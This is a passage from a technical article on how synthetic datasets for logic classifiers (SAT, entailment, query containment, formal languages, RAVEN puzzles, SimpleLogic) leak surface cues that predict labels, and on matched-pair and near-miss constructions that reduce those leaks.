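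α₁ = 10/5 = 2, α₂ = 8/30 ≈ 0.267, and α₂/α₁ ≈ 0.133 = 2/15.

The query q has to be much less constrained than p because it must return everything that p returns. In the simplest case, where the queries only check whether matching rows exist, containment holds exactly when each variable in q can be replaced throughout with a variable from p so that every conjunction of q becomes a conjunction of p. If q contains R₁(a, b, c) and shares none of those variables with its other conjunctions, it can match any R₁ conjunction in p. If q contains R₁(a, a, b), it can match only an R₁ conjunction in p with the same variable in its first two columns. Each repetition in q adds a requirement, so raising α₂ makes containment less likely. Raising α₁ makes it more likely, because p then has more conjunctions, with more repetitions, for q to match.

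Containment is thus likely when α₂/α₁ is well below 2/15 and unlikely when it is well above. The paper's appendix reverses these two cases, which contradicts its own definitions, but the error does not affect the balanced setting.

### Features that still vary with the label

Yehuda and colleagues write that syntactic features alone are "unlikely to help" a classifier, because positive and negative pairs have the same sizes and constraint levels. They report no test of this, but their definitions allow a rough check. The calculations below are an analysis of μ, not results from the paper. They cover the simplest case described above and ignore constants.

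The smallest pairs, from μ(1, 1), have one conjunction in each query. A ratio of 2/15 then requires, for example, 4 variables for p and 30 for q. If the two queries name different tables, which happens half the time, p is never contained in q. If they name the same table, containment fails only when q repeats a variable and p lacks the same repetition. With 30 variables to draw from, q's three variables are all different about 90% of the time, and p sometimes matches the repetitions in the rest, so containment holds in about 93% of same-table pairs. Overall, about 46% of pairs are positive, which is close to even odds, but the rule "contained if the table names match" is right about 96% of the time. Because comparing table names is nearly enough to classify queries this small, even a perfect score on them is little evidence of how well a classifier handles harder pairs.

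Larger pairs leak less obviously. In the example from μ(10, 8), q has 24 places to fill from 30 variables. The number of different variables that actually appear in it, d, averages 16.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. There are 5^d ways to replace them with p's five variables. Those five variables and two tables allow 2 · 5³ = 250 possible conjunctions, of which p contains about ten, so a given conjunction of q lands on one of p's with probability of about 1/25. If q's eight conjunctions behaved independently, the expected number of successful replacements would be

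5^d · (1/25)⁸ = 5^(d − 16).

This is 0.04 when q has 14 distinct variables, 1 when it has 16 and 25 when it has 18. The conjunctions share variables, so they aren't independent and the exact values are unreliable. The upward trend is sound, though, because giving separate names to two occurrences of the same variable removes a requirement on q and can never destroy a containment. Queries q with more distinct variables should therefore be positive more often, and a classifier that only counts those variables should beat chance.

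The classes are balanced if they are equally likely over the whole distribution μ. Balancing the feature d would also require them to be equally likely at every value of d, which μ does not provide. Fixing a generator's parameters balances only the features those parameters determine. Any feature that still varies from draw to draw may carry information about the label.

### Simple features predict satisfiability at the threshold

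Xu and colleagues measured this effect for random 3-SAT. They computed 61 features of each formula, covering its size, graph structure, balance of positive and negative literals, and linear relaxation, a simplified version of the problem. They left out features from short solver runs, which can solve an easy formula outright. Their earlier study had included such features and reached 86% accuracy on formulas with 400 variables. In the new study, they trained decision forests, which are collections of trees of yes-or-no rules that vote on the label, and tested them on new formulas of the same size. Median accuracy was between 68% and 76% at every size from 100 to 600 variables, compared with 50% for guessing.

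Two features provided most of this accuracy. One is the average imbalance between positive and negative literals,

(2/n) · Σᵢ |0.5 − Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Nᵢ)|,

where variable i appears Pᵢ times without a negation and Nᵢ times with one. A variable that appears nine times without and three times with a negation contributes 0.5 to the average. Imbalance makes a formula easier to satisfy, because setting that variable to true satisfies nine of its twelve clauses at once.

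The other feature comes from the linear relaxation, which lets variables take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only true or false. Xu and colleagues measured how far each variable's value was from 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, and how much this distance varied across the formula. High variation suggests that the formula is satisfiable. This feature needs no search for an assignment, but it is much slower to compute than a count. For a formula with 550 variables, the features based on the relaxation took 41 seconds, while the other 55 features together took about a tenth of a second.

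| Features used | 100–325 variables | 375–600 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the relaxation | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Variation and literal imbalance | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Ten selected features | 69.7% | 72.8% |

A decision tree with three leaves, built from the two features and trained on 100-variable formulas, stayed above 65% accuracy at every size. It predicts "satisfiable" if the variation is high or the literals are unbalanced, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. Xu and colleagues conjecture that its accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin however large the formulas become.

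Both cues are related to satisfiability, unlike a news agency's name, which is an artifact of how the data was generated. A random formula with more literal imbalance, for example, is more likely to be satisfiable. But a network can use that imbalance without looking for a satisfying assignment, so 70% accuracy on perfectly balanced threshold data is not evidence that the network searches for one.

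### What neural networks reached there

Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, trained networks directly on formulas instead of on prepared features. They generated 10,000 formulas at each of eleven sizes, exactly half of them satisfiable. Their "exchangeable" network gives the same answer regardless of the order of the clauses or variables. They compared it with a message-passing network, in which clauses and literals repeatedly exchange information, and with decision forests that used the features of Xu and colleagues. The networks in the table also learned to predict satisfying assignments, which slightly improved their average accuracy.

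| Variables | Decision forest | Exchangeable | Message-passing | Exchangeable, trained on 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.1% | – |
| 300 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 600 | 81.3% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 80.9% |

Over all sizes, both networks averaged about 79% and the forests about 73%. At 600 variables, the networks in the table led the forest by only 2.4 and 0.5 points, differences that could be due to chance in a test set of 1,000 formulas. An image-style convolutional network, whose output depends on the order of clauses and variables, never exceeded 50.5%.

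The way accuracy changes with formula size suggests that the networks rely on statistical cues. Solving a formula takes milliseconds at 100 variables and hours at 600, yet the exchangeable network became more accurate as formulas grew, even when it had trained only on the smallest ones. A network that searched for assignments in a fixed number of steps should have become less accurate. Cameron and colleagues also found that the network's internal summaries varied less between formulas at larger sizes, as averages over more clauses would. They conjecture that the network computes a quantity that behaves this way.

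Recent work on finding assignments supports this reading. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, estimated the density up to which each method reliably finds a satisfying assignment in very large 3-SAT formulas. They estimated 3.8 for NeuroSAT, a message-passing network, 4.1 for its successor QuerySAT, and 4.2 for the best classical search. Both networks thus stop finding assignments reliably before the density reaches the threshold, whereas the classifiers of Cameron and colleagues still label most formulas correctly there. The comparison is indirect because the networks were trained differently and the estimates are for much larger formulas.

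*Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) applied the sampling method to English. Each example is a set of sentences such as "Every carpenter admires some writer", and the classifier must decide whether the set is satisfiable, meaning that all its sentences can be true together. The parameters are the number of sentences per noun and, in the richer kinds of English, the number per verb. The paper used only settings at which 35% to 65% of random sets were satisfiable, and labelled the sets with the solver Z3. Language models fine-tuned on 120,000 examples scored 88–89% on the simplest of five kinds of English and 70–71% on the most complex. On the largest problems, which had more nouns and verbs than any in training, one of these models scored 71% on the simplest kind and 58% on the most complex.

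A band of settings is easier to find than an exact threshold, but it lets a classifier use the parameters to help predict the label. At settings where 65% of sets are satisfiable, a classifier that always answers "satisfiable" is right 65% of the time, and it can recognise such settings by counting sentences and nouns. Madusanka and colleagues balanced the two classes in each dataset, which does not by itself remove this cue. They also acknowledge that some of their problems are probably trivial even inside the band.

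### The cost of labelling at the threshold

Solvers are slowest at the setting that balances the classes. Below the threshold, a formula has many satisfying assignments and a solver soon finds one, while well above it, the solver quickly finds contradictions. Near the threshold, both take longer to find. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) timed the standard procedure, which draws random formulas and runs the solver CaDiCaL until it has one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable example.

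| Variables | Median time per pair | Time for a million formulas on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 milliseconds | 75 minutes |
| 200 | 0.5 seconds | 3 days |
| 250 | 4.1 seconds | 24 days |
| 500 | about 28 hours (extrapolated) | about 1,600 years |

The last column multiplies the median time by 500,000 pairs. Solvers specialised for random formulas are faster, but their running time also grows exponentially. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the median time rose by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 variables beyond 200, and reached ten hours at 600 variables. Even with a limit of ten hours of processor time per formula, 117 of the 1,000 largest formulas remained unsolved. Xu and colleagues counted these as unsatisfiable because repeated runs of a fast search program had found no satisfying assignment. This was reasonable, but it means some labels at that size are well-supported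 guesses. Dropping the formulas instead would have removed mostly unsatisfiable ones and upset the balance between the classes.

Query containment has the same problem, so Yehuda and colleagues drew only a small seed set of training examples from μ and expanded it by rewriting.

Gal and colleagues avoid the solver by planting an assignment in each satisfiable formula. For each unsatisfiable formula, they choose three variables, add all eight clauses that can be made by negating none, some or all of them, and fill the rest of the formula with other clauses. No assignment can satisfy all eight, so the formula is certain to be unsatisfiable. Generating a pair with 250 variables takes 9 milliseconds instead of 4 seconds.

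Gal and colleagues matched the other clauses to a standard benchmark on the number of literals in each clause that a reference assignment makes true. However, the eight added clauses are still easy to detect. No satisfiable formula can contain them, and a random formula of this size almost never has eight clauses on the same three variables. A program that looks for such a group could therefore label every generated formula without solving any. Their network did improve on ordinary benchmark formulas as its training set grew, so it must have learned something besides this cue. But a test set from their generator could not be used to measure how much.

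## Matched pairs and groups that differ in what decides the label

Threshold sampling balances the classes as a whole, but it draws each positive and each negative separately, so features such as literal imbalance can still differ between them. A generator has more control if it builds a positive and a negative together and lets them differ only in a detail that changes the label.

Suppose a dataset splits into pairs of one positive and one negative, and a surface feature φ has the same value for both members of every pair. For any value v, the examples with φ(x) = v then consist of whole pairs, so exactly half of them are positive, which is feature balance. If several features agree within every pair, so does any combination of them, so the combinations are balanced too. Balancing features one at a time doesn't guarantee this. Pairing doesn't guarantee balance for features on which the two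 members differ, and some must differ, or no classifier could tell the members apart.

### Two formulas that differ in one literal

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to train the message-passing network NeuroSAT. The paper's generator, SR(n), makes a pair of formulas over n variables in four steps.

1. It draws a random clause. The clause has at least two literals and a little over four on average, all with different variables, and each is negated with probability 1/2.
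2. It adds the clause to the formula and runs a solver. If the formula is still satisfiable, it returns to step 1.
3. When some clause cₘ makes the formula unsatisfiable, it stores c₁, …, cₘ as the negative example.
4. It reverses the sign of one literal in cₘ, which gives a new clause cₘ′, and stores c₁, …, cₘ₋₁, cₘ′ as the positive example.

The second formula is always satisfiable. Some assignment satisfies c₁, …, cₘ₋₁, because the formula was satisfiable until cₘ was added. That assignment must make cₘ false, since the first formula is unsatisfiable. Every literal in a false clause is false, so reversing the sign of any one of them makes the clause true. The same assignment therefore satisfies cₘ′ as well as the earlier clauses.

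For example, the generator might draw (x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y) and (¬x ∨ z). The first two clauses force x to be true, and the third then forces z to be true. Adding (¬x ∨ ¬z) makes the formula unsatisfiable. Changing this clause to (x ∨ ¬z) makes the formula satisfiable again, with x and z both true.

The two formulas have the same variables in each clause, so they also have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same number of occurrences of every variable. Any feature that ignores negation signs, however complicated, therefore has the same value for both and cannot predict the label.

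Features that depend on the signs can differ. The number of negations changes by one, and the balance of positive and negative literals changes for one variable. In the example, x appears twice with and twice without a negation in the unsatisfiable formula, but once with and three times without in the satisfiable one. This is likely to be a general tendency, because a variable that appears mostly without negations is more often forced to be true, so the clause that causes the contradiction tends to contain its negation. Reversing that literal makes the variable more one-sided. Literal imbalance, one of the two main cues that Xu and colleagues found in random formulas, should therefore still tend to be slightly higher in the satisfiable member.

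The cue is very weak when a classifier sees one formula at a time. By a rough calculation, with 40 variables and about 20 occurrences of each, the change in average imbalance is about a tenth of the normal variation in average imbalance between formulas. A rule based on this cue alone would be right at most about 52% of the time. The cue would be much stronger if a classifier could see both members of a pair together, because everything else would cancel out.

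The problems in SR(40) have 40 variables and almost 200 clauses on average. Selsam and colleagues could not train an LSTM, a network that reads its input in sequence, to exceed 50% accuracy even on its own training data. NeuroSAT, trained on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, correctly labelled 85% of the test problems, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. It did this largely by finding satisfying assignments.

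The construction needs a solver call for every clause, so labelling large formulas is still slow. It also covers only part of the task. Every unsatisfiable formula it makes becomes satisfiable if its last clause is deleted, so formulas with two separate contradictions never appear. Formulas with only a few clauses and very many solutions appear only by chance.

### When the difference always falls in the same place

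A second generator by Selsam and colleagues shows that a one-literal difference is not enough to prevent a shortcut. Unlike the first, it uses a planted contradiction, a small unsatisfiable set of clauses called a core, which becomes satisfiable when one particular literal changes sign. The generator starts with the satisfiable version of the core, adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and then makes it satisfiable again by reversing a literal in the last clause. The result is the positive example, and replacing the satisfiable core with the unsatisfiable one gives the negative example.

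The pairs again match in every count that ignores signs. But the generator used only three cores, of three to nine clauses, and the deciding literal was always inside one of them. A network with the same architecture as NeuroSAT reached 100% accuracy, apparently by recognising the cores. Selsam and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it had memorised them, and they found no evidence of a general method for proving formulas unsatisfiable. In SR(n), by contrast, the reversed literal is in the last clause added, which is drawn at random, and whether that clause causes a contradiction depends on the rest of the formula.

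*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) still uses SR(n), training on 25,000 pairs, and says the design prevents learning from superficial features. This is exactly true of features that ignore signs and nearly true of literal imbalance. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) tests on pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differ in one literal. It also uses two unpaired test sets, one of ordinary random formulas and one in which some variables and signs are more common than others.

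Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction when they tested language models. They took random unsatisfiable formulas and tried reversing a literal, then replacing a variable, then deleting a clause, stopping at the first edit that made the formula satisfiable. They found a satisfiable partner for every formula. The last two edits produce less closely matched pairs, because replacing a variable changes how often it occurs and deleting a clause shortens the formula. If all the original formulas had the same number of clauses, a classifier trained on these pairs could learn that any formula with one fewer clause is satisfiable. This matters little when the pairs are used only to test models that never trained on them.

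The same idea works for sentences. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* uses simple kinds of English in which a set of sentences is contradictory exactly when it contains one of a few forbidden chains of implications. One such chain is "Every artist is a beekeeper", "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" and "Some artist is not a carpenter". To make a satisfiable example, the generator reverses one implication, for instance changing "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" to "Every carpenter is a beekeeper", and checks that the other sentences do not cause a contradiction. The reversal keeps the words and sentence lengths the same.

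For some of its data, however, *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) removes the contradictory sets with short proofs, then removes satisfiable sets at random to restore class balance. This can undo the matching. For example, if sets with short proofs also tend to have fewer sentences of some kind, the number of those sentences begins to predict the label.

### Four formulas, each with both labels

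An entailment problem has a premise A and a conclusion B, and either one alone can contain clues to the label. In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) measured these clues in a dataset made by drawing random pairs of formulas and keeping equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments. The premise was true under an average of 3.7 truth assignments in entailments and 10.3 in non-entailments. Entailments also more often had "and" as the main connective of the premise and "or" as the main connective of the conclusion. These differences are expected because a premise true under fewer assignments entails more formulas, and a conclusion true under more assignments is entailed by more formulas.

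Their solution was to use every formula twice, once in a positive example and once in a negative one. They generated groups of four formulas such that

A₁ ⊨ B₁, A₂ ⊨ B₂, A₁ ⊭ B₂, A₂ ⊭ B₁.

To find such groups, their program uses a solver to collect pairs in which A entails B. It then searches for two of these pairs in which neither A entails its new B after the conclusions are swapped.

No feature of A alone can predict the label in this data. Each group contains A₁ in one positive and one negative example, and the same holds for A₂. Any feature computed from A has the same value in both examples that share a formula, so exactly half the examples at each value are positive. The same argument applies to B. A classifier that sees only one side must give the same answer to both examples that share a formula on that side, so it gets exactly one of them right, and its accuracy over complete groups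 is 50% even with unlimited computing power.

The groups also restrict classifiers that score each side separately and add the results. If s(A, B) = g(A) + h(B), then

s(A₁, B₁) + s(A₂, B₂) = s(A₁, B₂) + s(A₂, B₁).

The scores of the two positives add up to the same total as the scores of the two negatives, so no threshold can have both positives above it and both negatives below it. A classifier that applies a threshold to this score therefore gets at most three of the four examples right.

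Features that combine the two sides are a different matter. Evans and colleagues illustrate their method with A₁ = p, B₁ = p ∨ q, A₂ = ¬p ∧ ¬q and B₂ = ¬q:

| A | B | Negation in A | Negation in B | A ⊨ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p ∨ q | No | No | Yes |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | ¬q | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p | ¬q | No | Yes | No |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | p ∨ q | Yes | No | No |

In these four examples, the label is positive exactly when both sides contain a negation or neither does. A program could use this rule to classify all four correctly without checking entailment. The formulas in the actual dataset are longer, and one small group does not show that the rule works there, but the construction does not rule out joint cues of this kind.

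Evans and colleagues wanted both classes to have the same average number of variables that appear in B but not in A. They measured a difference that remained even with the groups.

| Average over 50,000 examples | Simple sampling: positive | Simple sampling: negative | Groups: positive | Groups: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments that satisfy A | 3.7 | 10.3 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Share of A with "and" as main connective | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
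| Share of B with "or" as main connective | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Variables in B but not in A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.60 |

The groups completely remove differences in the premise or conclusion alone, but only reduce the difference that depends on both. They also exclude contradictory premises, which entail everything, and conclusions that are always true, which everything entails, because neither can be part of a non-entailment.

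The training set held 100,000 examples. The easy test set used formulas with 1 to 10 connectives, as in training, and the hard one used formulas with 15 to 20. The results describe small networks from 2018, trained from scratch:

| Network | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, linear | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Word counts, several layers | 57.1% | 51.0% |
| Transformer | 56.8% | 50.8% |
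| Convolutional | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| LSTM | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| TreeLSTM | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for PossibleWorldNet, 99.3% and 97.3%, and slightly higher ones for the layered word-count network.

The two word-count networks ignore the order of symbols. The linear one adds separate scores for A and B, as in the equation above, and stays close to chance. The layered one can combine information from both sides, and its 57.1% on 5,000 test examples is too high to be luck. Since no feature of A or B alone can help, it must have used a cue that depends on both, perhaps the number of new variables. This leak is small and almost disappears on the hard test, but the same network scored 55.8% on another test set with even longer formulas.

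TreeLSTM, the best of the standard networks, and PossibleWorldNet both receive each formula already parsed into its parts. PossibleWorldNet then evaluates formulas A and B in up to 256 randomly generated "worlds" and multiplies the results, so a single world in which A holds and B fails can be enough to reject an entailment. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the definition of entailment built into its design.

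Evans and colleagues did not use the groups for two further test sets, one with 20 to 26 variables per formula and one drawn from logic textbooks. Instead, they made each negative by altering the conclusion of a positive. The premise still appears with both labels, but the altered conclusion appears only in a negative, so the guarantee no longer holds for B. A network trained on such data could learn to recognise altered conclusions.

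### Wrong options that reveal the right one

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, because the way a generator makes the wrong options (the negatives) can reveal the right one (the positive). RAVEN is a large set of generated puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle shows eight images in a three-by-three grid with one place empty, and the solver must choose the image that continues the pattern from eight options (Song and Yuan, 2024, *D4C*).

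RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a small grey triangle, and two of the seven wrong options change its shape, two its size and three its colour. Then six of the eight options are triangles, six are small and five are grey. Only the right answer has all three of the most common values, so a program can find it by counting, without using the grid. Counting works whenever the changes are spread over several attributes.

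A repaired version, I-RAVEN, keeps the puzzles and replaces the options. In the simplest case, the generator chooses three attributes and one alternative value for each, and outputs all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each value then appears in four options, so that four are triangles and four are squares, for example. Every option also differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two, and from one in all three. Counting therefore favours none of them and is right 12.5% of the time.

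The standard check is a partial-input baseline, a network that is given the answer options but not the grid. Such networks score close to chance on I-RAVEN but far above chance on RAVEN, so a high score on RAVEN is weak evidence of reasoning.

Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) measured a similar leak in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*. In their visual puzzles, a source row of three images follows one of four relations in some domain. For example, the number of shapes may increase steadily. A target row shows two images in a domain that may be different, such as the colour of lines. The network must choose which of four options completes the target row by the same relation.

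At first, the wrong options had random values from the target domain. They looked plausible, but usually only the right option completed any relation. A network could therefore ignore the source row and pick the option that formed a regular pattern. Hill and colleagues trained a network that never saw the source row, and after long training it was right 97% of the time.

They then made every wrong option complete the target row by a different relation. All four options now form regular patterns, and only the source row shows which one is right. The source-blind network's accuracy fell to 32%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a small leak seems to have remained.

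Training on these contrasting options also helped complete networks with unfamiliar puzzles. The table shows accuracy on test questions that themselves had contrasting options.

| Test puzzles | Trained on random wrong options | Trained on contrasting options |
|---|---|---|
| New pairing of familiar domains | 58% | 83% |
| Target domain absent from training | about 60% | about 80% |
| New values between familiar ones | 45% | 93% |

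These tests favour the networks that trained on the same kind of options. In the second experiment, the contrast-trained network did somewhat worse on questions with random wrong options than the network trained on such questions, though training on a mix of both kinds recovered most of the loss. In a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of both kinds of test question, four architectures scored 72–79% on new pairings of domains after ordinary training and 82–95% after training on contrasting options, so familiarity with the format does not fully explain the advantage.

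### Strings just outside a language

A formal language is a set of strings, and a recogniser is a program that decides whether a given string belongs to it. For many languages, random strings make poor negative examples. For instance, only one of the roughly 10¹² binary strings of length 40 belongs to the language of strings that repeat "01", such as 010101. Almost any random string of that length contains "00" or "11" many times, so a network needs to detect only one occurrence to reject it.

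*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) draws half its negatives at random and makes the other half by editing valid strings. Each edit inserts, replaces or deletes one symbol. The number of edits follows a geometric distribution, so about half the strings receive one edit, a quarter receive two, and so on. An edited string may still belong to the language, so a program checks every candidate and draws again if it is valid. The method needs only a way to sample valid strings and a membership test, so it works for many languages without special rules. It is impractical when almost every string is valid.

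Small edits do not remove every surface feature. For example, a string of correctly nested brackets of two types, such as ( [ ] ), has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type. Any single insertion, deletion or replacement makes these counts unequal, so a program that only counts brackets can reject every string with one edit, which is at least half the edited negatives. The program would wrongly accept ) (, where the counts agree but the order is wrong, but turning ( ) into ) ( takes two edits. For this bracket language, exchanging two symbols would produce harder negatives than changing one.

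Butoi and colleagues trained small networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The table shows the mean accuracy over ten runs, with the best of four training objectives for each network.

| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "01" | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| Nested brackets, depth up to 3 | 70% | 95% | 91% |
| Odd number of 1s | 56% | 71% | 90% |
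| A string, a marker and an exact copy | 63% | 76% | 69% |

For the first two languages, they also measured how the transformer's error varied with a negative's distance from the language, which is the smallest number of edits that would make the string valid. The error was highest for strings one or two edits away, even though such strings were common in training. So training on hard negatives did not ensure that the network learned to reject them. Butoi and colleagues did not train a comparison network without edited negatives, so their results don't show how much the edits helped.

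One language in their data consists of a series of moves around a five-position circle, followed by the final position. The best network of each type reached 93% on this language, but most negatives in the test can be rejected by format alone, so the score is little evidence that a network can follow the moves. All of these networks struggled with negatives that had the right format but the wrong final digit. Larger networks, more training data and more hard negatives did not solve the problem.

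*MLRegTest* gives the broadest measurement of the gap between random and near-miss negatives. Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built it from 1,800 regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The training data contain equal numbers of positives and negatives at each length from 20 to 29, so length cannot predict the label. One kind of test set contains random strings, and the other contains pairs of strings that differ by one edit and have opposite labels.

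| Mean accuracy | Random test strings | Pairs one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| Length 20–29 | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Length 31–50 | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Testing on near-miss pairs lowered accuracy by about 16 points, while testing on longer strings lowered it by about 5. These are averages over 21,600 networks of four types. All of them were trained on random negatives, so the experiment shows how much such training leaves unlearned, but not whether including near-miss negatives in training would have closed the gap.

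van der Poel and colleagues also found a leak in the way they first sampled positives. In one language, every string must contain "aa" somewhere, and the alphabet has 64 symbols. Their program chose each symbol at random from those that still allowed a valid string. Since "aa" rarely occurs by chance, the program usually reached the end without it and had to put it there. Nearly every positive would have ended in "aa", and a network could have looked only at the last two symbols. They changed the program so that all valid strings of a given length were equally likely.

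The right negatives depend on the skill being tested. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) uses Butoi and colleagues' mixture of random and edited strings as negatives for most of its languages. For the language of true Boolean formulas, such as "true and not false", it instead uses correctly written formulas that evaluate to false. A random edit to a true formula often produces a string that isn't a formula, which a network could reject by checking its form.

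### Letting a network choose the negatives

A generator can produce contrasting options and well-formed false formulas only if the rules behind the data are built into it. Hill and colleagues also tried to obtain hard negatives without using such rules. They used a symbolic version of the analogy task, in which the relations are functions of a set of numbers, such as its minimum, maximum or sum, and the test questions pair domains in ways not seen in training.

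| Wrong options in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 25% (chance) |
| Built from the other functions | 89% |
| Random, keeping those the network scores highest | 77% |
| Produced by a second network | 62% |

The method in the third row generates many random options and trains only on those that the network scores highest. Some of these happen to equal the value of another function, so they are the same options a designer would have built. When Hill and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell from 77% to 43%. These options had therefore provided most of the benefit, although 43% is still well above chance.

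In the last method, a second network learns to propose options that the first network will score highly. The most convincing option is the right answer, so the second network could propose it, and training would then label it as wrong. Hill and colleagues' second network receives only the target set, which isn't enough to identify the function the question requires, so it can produce the right answer only by chance.

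Song and Yuan apply a similar method to RAVEN. They argue that a network trained to score options learns only the boundary between the right and wrong options it has seen, so unconvincing wrong options leave that boundary imprecise. In one test, they gave a trained network 20 puzzles with identical rules. Its internal representations of the rule were consistent within each puzzle but not across puzzles, which suggests it hadn't learned a general concept of the rule.

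Song and Yuan's first remedy adds options from other puzzles to each puzzle. They call this rudimentary and are unsure how much it improves the wrong options. Their doubt is reasonable, because an image from an unrelated puzzle may be easy to reject. Their second remedy trains a generator to produce wrong options that the reasoning network scores higher than the original wrong options. They report that the two remedies significantly improved several networks.

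Near misses also appear to help language models. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) scores each answer by its log-likelihood under a model trained on correct answers, minus a weighted log-likelihood under a second model trained on incorrect ones. Training the second model on irrelevant text helped somewhat, but training it on plausible wrong answers worked best.

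## Removing a measured surface feature by dropping examples

Matched construction needs a generator that can build a positive and a negative together. When the examples already exist, or the generator is hard to change, an engineer can measure a surface feature, find the values at which one label is more common, and drop examples with that label until both labels are equally common at each of those values. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this method on SimpleLogic, a set of rule-reasoning problems in English, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022).

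### A task that BERT can represent

A SimpleLogic problem gives some facts, some rules and a query, and its label is positive if the query follows from the facts and rules. For example, the facts might be "Alice is kind" and "Alice is calm", and the rules "if kind and calm, then helpful", "if helpful, then friendly" and "if proud, then rude". Forward chaining computes the label exactly. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are already proved, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Here it proves "helpful" and then "friendly", so the query "Alice is friendly" is positive with depth 2. The query "Alice is rude" is negative, because nothing proves that Alice is proud.

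Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and depths range from 0 to 6. Forward chaining is fast, so labeling takes far less computation here than in satisfiability.

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT, a language model from 2018, has enough capacity for the task. They chose its weights by hand. The first layer converts each rule into a list of conditions and a conclusion, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. To do so, it looks up each condition among the conclusions proved so far and assigns it a value of 0.8 to 1 if it finds a proof and 0 to 0.2 if it doesn't. It then adds the three values (treating missing conditions as true) to get a sum s, and computes

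10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

When three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the output is exactly 1. If one of them is unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the output is 0. The 12-layer version solves every problem up to depth 10, so lack of capacity does not explain why a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic.

### Two samplers for the same task

Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would give almost no variety in size. Large problems outnumber small ones so heavily that over 99.99% of the problems drawn would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers instead.

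The rule-first sampler draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules uniformly from their ranges, fills in random facts and rules, picks a random query and finds its label by forward chaining. The label-first sampler, a form of planting, arranges the adjectives in layers and marks each one true or false at random. It then gives each adjective above the first layer a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and share its truth value, and adds random rules that don't contradict the marks. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts. Both samplers can produce every SimpleLogic problem, so both are complete in Yehuda and colleagues' sense.

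The researchers drew 80,000 examples per depth from each sampler and trained BERT on them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
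| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

LP* is a slight variant of the label-first sampler that tends to give each conclusion more alternative proofs. Even a network trained on both original samplers fell to 55.2% accuracy on it at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, because the correct procedure doesn't depend on which sampler produced the problem. Long proofs cannot be the only difficulty, since the label-first network was already close to guessing on rule-first problems at depth 2, while the rule-first network still handled label-first problems well up to depth 3, with 96.0% accuracy.

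### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Suppose a generator fixes the facts and the query, then adds random rules one at a time. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so the probability of a positive label can't fall as the number of rules grows. This holds for any method of choosing rules that doesn't depend on the label.

In the rule-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are positive, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. The rise need not be perfectly steady, because problems with more rules also tend to have more adjectives to prove. The argument doesn't directly cover the label-first sampler, which fixes the labels before it writes the rules. Zhang and colleagues still measured an upward trend in that sampler's data, and in uniformly drawn problems. The shape of the curve differs in each case, so a network that relies on one sampler's curve will make errors on another's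 data.

The number of facts predicts the label for the same reason. A less obvious feature is the branching factor,

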